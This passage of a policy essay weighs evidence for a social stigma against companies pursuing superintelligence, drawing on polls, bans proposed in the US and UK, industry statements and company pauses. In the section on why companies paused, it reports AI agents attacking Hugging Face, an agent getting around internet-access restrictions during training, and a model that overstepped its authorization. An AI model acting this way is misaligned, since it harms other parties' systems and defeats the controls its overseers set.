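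A third possibility is to let an international body authorize force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft superintelligence agreement also allows attacks as a last resort. A collective decision should carry less stigma than a unilateral one, partly because the accuser has to show its evidence to sceptics. In 2003 the United States and Britain failed to persuade sceptics on the Security Council to back an invasion of Iraq. They invaded anyway and found no stockpiles of the weapons they had warned about.

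The United States and China can both veto Security Council action and would both have a veto on the draft agreement's executive council. Authorized force could therefore be used against a bid in a third country, but hardly against the two states MAIM mainly concerns.

The last compromise is to make the norm against bids strong enough that strikes are seldom necessary. Most states have gone without nuclear weapons, and nobody had to bomb them. If bids were rare and already disgraceful, governments would have fewer suspects to investigate, and a strike on a proven violator would carry less stigma. But nearly everyone would have to follow the norm. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would probably give them a couple of years. Sanctions and chip controls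 might be enough for most of the remaining states, with sabotage held in reserve.

This compromise depends on the norm that campaigners are still trying to create. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the threat of sabotage instead, because they think governments won't hurry to accept verification until they fear sabotage. They may be right about what motivates governments, but that fear also gives a government a reason to hide its most advanced work, which would make the work harder for inspectors to find once a treaty was in place.

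## Evidence of stigma in the open pursuit of superintelligence

In March 2025 Alexandr Wang helped propose that governments threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Three months later Mark Zuckerberg put him in charge of Meta's AI work, in a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta could hardly have chosen that name if most people saw bids for superintelligence the way they see poison gas.

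A weaker stigma might still exist, or be growing. There are five signs to look for, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example from another stigma | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors hide the act | He Jiankui kept his experiment secret | Trade secrets |
| They excuse it | The United States explained why it still needed land mines | Ordinary public relations |
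| Others condemn them | Scientists denounced He Jiankui | Party politics or rivalry |
| They pay for it | He lost his job and went to prison | Anger about something else |
| People abstain at a cost | Kate Adamala gave up her work on a mirror cell | Safety practice or fear of lawsuits |

Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies often made excuses for pursuing superintelligence and faced growing condemnation. But they rarely hid the goal and suffered little for pursuing it. Several paused or delayed work, and these decisions are the hardest evidence to interpret.

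### An open goal

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and announced that superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product. By the following April investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. A year later Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence" (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk welcomed the arrival of superintelligence (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*).

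Governments that want nuclear weapons usually do not admit it. Israel has never confirmed that it has any, and Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. AI companies keep their methods secret from competitors, but they advertise the goal of building superintelligence because it attracts researchers and money.

Some of these announcements are weaker evidence than they look. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" sounds more like a very good assistant than a machine that could overpower a government. Newer announcements may only repeat the American government's new name for AI. The statements by Sutskever and Altman are better evidence, because they predate that name and clearly referred to AI that surpasses people.

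American politicians have been open about wanting to win, too. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, using the comparison with the bomb to recommend it. In November 2025 senators introduced a resolution to ensure that the United States "achieves and maintains artificial intelligence dominance" (Congress Docket's *A resolution affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States' advantage* (2025)). BillTrack50 (2025) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as sponsors. In July 2025 President Trump promised that America would win the AI race.

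A government can want the best AI without wanting superintelligence, so the resolution and Trump's promise are weaker evidence than the commission's proposal. But politicians who talk about dominance seldom add that they don't mean superintelligence, and we would expect them to if bids for it carried much stigma.

### Excuses

Company leaders do justify themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if Anthropic did not build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first, but that "building it too fast is reckless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". By Tannenwald's test, this is a sign of a norm because Amodei accepts the burden of justification.

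The adjectives that companies attach to superintelligence may also be a mild excuse. They suggest that the companies know the plain word worries people. Sutskever uses "safe" and Zuckerberg uses "personal". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced in November 2025 that his team would build a "humanist" superintelligence with limits on what it could do.

Wang gave a more elaborate excuse in a long essay he posted on X on 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician said he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. Wang wrote that AI would soon be able to automate all AI research, and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that a good future "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different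 actions" from its default path. But Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

When people reacted angrily, Wang replied that other companies' leaders had said much the same (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg wanted all companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improving AI. By then Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure.

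Excuses like these are evidence of a norm, but probably one against carelessness rather than against pursuing superintelligence. Oil companies also talk about safety, but that doesn't show that drilling for oil is taboo. Suleyman comes closest to disowning superintelligence, since he rejects the unlimited kind. The others deny only that their pursuit of it is reckless, whereas Syria denied using gas at all.

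### What the public thinks

Polls consistently find opposition to superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 60 percent of British adults favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans. That October the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

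Both polls came from campaigners, with ControlAI paying for the British one. The American figure also combines people who would never accept superintelligence with people who would accept it after enough testing, a position Amodei could probably share. Gallup, which had no such stake, asked Americans in spring 2025 to choose between rules for AI safety and faster development. Eighty percent chose the rules even if they slowed AI down, and 9 percent chose speed. But about 80 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

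None of these questions measures stigma directly. Pollsters could measure it better by asking people whether they would be ashamed if their daughter took a job at Safe Superintelligence. They could also copy *Atomic Aversion* and tell respondents that the forbidden option has an advantage. If opposition to superintelligence fell sharply when respondents read that China was six months behind, it would be more a preference than a taboo.

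The reaction to Wang's essay is a little more informative, because nobody prompted it. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former chief speechwriter, called the situation madness and wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the leading companies from handing control to machines. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take. The response crossed the usual political lines, as Lichtenberg says, but Kelly was asking for action and did not say that Meta had done anything shameful.

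### Bills in Washington and London

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban AI that outperforms people, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar say the ban would include systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level.

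Under Sanders and Casar's bill, an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action to dissolve it permanently. Sanders and Casar themselves made the comparison with illegal nuclear weapons, and Gizmodo wrote that Sanders wanted superintelligence to be as "radioactive" as enriched uranium.

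The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both versions were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto any version the new Congress passed.

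In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote, on 8 September. Its definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities or make them ineffective (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The bill would let the government restrict "precursors", resources that could contribute materially to such a system. Sobel has said that superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

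More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. It was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

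Both bills condemn the goal of building superintelligence, which no national legislature had been asked to do before 2026. But their sponsors have little power to pass them. One bill comes from the American left, and its sponsors also blame "AI oligarchs", so someone who dislikes billionaires could support it without caring about superintelligence. Condemnation from people who usually side with the industry would be better evidence of stigma.

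One apparent example is a remark by Vice President JD Vance. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The remark would be striking from a member of the Trump administration, but Miotti runs the campaign behind the British bill and was collecting signs of support. The remark also applies only to companies building Frankenstein, and no company thinks it is doing that.

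### Ridicule

People who want a ban risk being stigmatized themselves. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) treats fear of AI as a craze and repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the Sanders bill in London. The TIME passage it cites says only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and was consulted on the American one. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, argued more soberly that a ban would be a "profound mistake" because it would delay medical and economic benefits. Neither treats support for superintelligence as something to apologize for.

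The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, met more good-natured mockery when it banned AGI. Its ordinance covers AI that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, admits the city can't enforce it yet because experts disagree about where that threshold lies. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that the council removed possible fines for users and a requirement that 95 percent of eligible voters approve any repeal.

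Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, said that everyone he had told about the ordinance had laughed out loud. He compared it to banning drugs that are "too strong" without defining the term. Cate takes the risks of AI seriously and would prefer the city to regulate things it controls, such as its traffic cameras. Rollo replied that a daily fine of $2,500 would mean nothing to OpenAI. He wants hundreds of cities to pass similar laws so that higher levels of government have to respond.

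His plan has a nuclear precedent. In 1980 Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free zone, and more than a hundred other British councils followed. Many people found these declarations ridiculous too, and they did not stop American cruise missiles from arriving in Britain in 1983. But they gave the anti-nuclear movement offices, money and a reason to hold local debates. Bloomington's ban could become useful in the same way if other cities copy it. Few people laugh at a law against chemical weapons, so for now the laughter at Bloomington's ban is fairly good evidence that the stigma is weak.

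### Condemning the goal or managing it

Governments have begun to treat superintelligence as a serious danger, but that doesn't necessarily mean they condemn attempts to build it. One test of condemnation is whether a company could build superintelligence and still keep every promise the government asked it to make.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, does not stop companies from openly pursuing superintelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and covers how companies supervise their work but not the aim of that work. It may even help a company bidding for superintelligence look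 respectable, since Wang cited Meta's part in it when he defended himself in November.

Trump has been consistent about this. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his emphasis on beating China with British policy. In June he signed an order that set up a process for companies to share new models with the government before release, but the process is also voluntary (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

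The United States and China agreed in September to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The closest nuclear equivalent is the superpowers' hotline, which made an accidental war less likely without requiring either side to say anything was wrong with its weapons. The talks don't include a norm against pursuing superintelligence, though they could still lead to one.

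China's criticism is mostly about tone and conduct. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" helped nobody. His remark could be read as condemning the race, the people who warn about it, or American policy in general.

Britain has come closest to condemning the pursuit of superintelligence. In December 2025 a British minister said only that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee that countries should "draw a line in the sand" and insist that humans always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November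 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists the compact's four principles, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

Burnham's principle would forbid a bid for superintelligence if nobody knew how to control the result. His own advisers at the government's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Together, the principle and the letter are an argument for Sobel's bill, which the government refuses to support. Until the government accepts that argument, a company can satisfy Burnham by promising to solve the control problem before it finishes building superintelligence.

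### What companies have paid

Companies have lost very little by pursuing superintelligence. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts the valuation at about $1.5 trillion. Meta raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 spending from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. Investors worry mainly about whether AI will be profitable.

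Data centres have met more opposition. Americans voted on roughly 45 local ballot measures about them in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to figures from Tom's Hardware that Landes cites. If voters had been punishing bids for superintelligence, these results would be the strongest evidence of stigma so far, because the restrictions make bids slower and more expensive.

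Landes attributes the results mainly to electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. He is probably right, since the measures restrict buildings whatever their owners use them for. A voter worried about her bill would be satisfied if the company paid for its own power station or moved to the next county, but neither would help someone who feared superintelligence. The two groups can still ally, as parents worried about fallout in milk did with opponents of the arms race in the 1950s, but campaigners would have to persuade many of the voters with local concerns to care about superintelligence as well.

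Individual employees haven't obviously suffered for condemning the goal either, which suggests that support for a ban is becoming respectable inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind both publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, which could dissolve companies like theirs. The Los Angeles Times quotes Scholz, speaking for himself, as saying that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

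### Why companies paused

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic made this change openly and went on to have its most successful year. A strong stigma would have made such a public reversal very hard.

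Later in 2026, however, several companies slowed down at some cost to themselves. There are three plausible reasons:

- Shame. The company thinks a bid is wrong, or fears that others do.
- Liability. It wants to avoid lawsuits, investigations or stricter laws.
- Ordinary safety practice. It has found a fault and wants to fix it first, as an airline does when it grounds a plane.

OpenAI's pauses look most like safety practice, because each followed a specific failure and had a technical condition for ending it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when it had stronger controls. In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and any use of tools by its most capable models until it had more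 safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorization. Customers would not want such a product and might sue if it damaged something, so liability could explain the decision to shelve the model as well as safety does. The two are hard to separate because a company that has just broken into someone else's computers also has legal reasons to be careful. Shame adds little to these explanations, because if OpenAI had been ashamed of its goal, it would have had reason to abandon Altman's plan, announced in October 2025, to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

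Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying there had been no security incident or credible suspicion of one. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and other commentary.

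Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week hold "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half its lead. Google released four new models in about five weeks, between mid-October and 18 November.

This abstention is a real sacrifice, and liability doesn't explain it well. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, and that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. A company that found the goal shameful would give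 it up even if it thought it could reach it safely and legally, and no leading company has done so.

Other company heads have also favored slowing down. Altman agreed in September that the industry needed to do so. Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that a somewhat slower pace would be better but would need coordination. Critics on the left and right suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Hot Air thinks Anthropic wants regulators it can influence.

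They may be right about the motives, but a norm can grow out of selfish behaviour, as Soviet propaganda against the bomb showed. Amodei evidently expected credit for announcing a delay. In 2024 people admired a company mainly for being ahead, so what they admire has changed slightly.

### Full self-improvement

The clearest condemnation from inside the industry is of one route to superintelligence, letting a model build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei called this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" in his November essay. He said AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

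People who agree on little else object to full self-improvement by AI. Wang doubts that anyone could control unlimited self-improvement, Burnham calls it a dangerous tipping point, and Casar wants to halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Rollo's ordinance in Bloomington, though unenforceable, also targets the point at which AI does essentially all of the training. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to stigmatize full self-improvement than superintelligence in general, which Musk can still celebrate in public.

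The agreement has required no sacrifice so far, because what it rules out isn't yet possible, and a token human approval would get around it. Some people in the industry also see the early stages as good news. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September, without apparent embarrassment, that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The norm will face its first serious test when a company believes that it could let a model build its successor unaided, and that a rival is about to do so.
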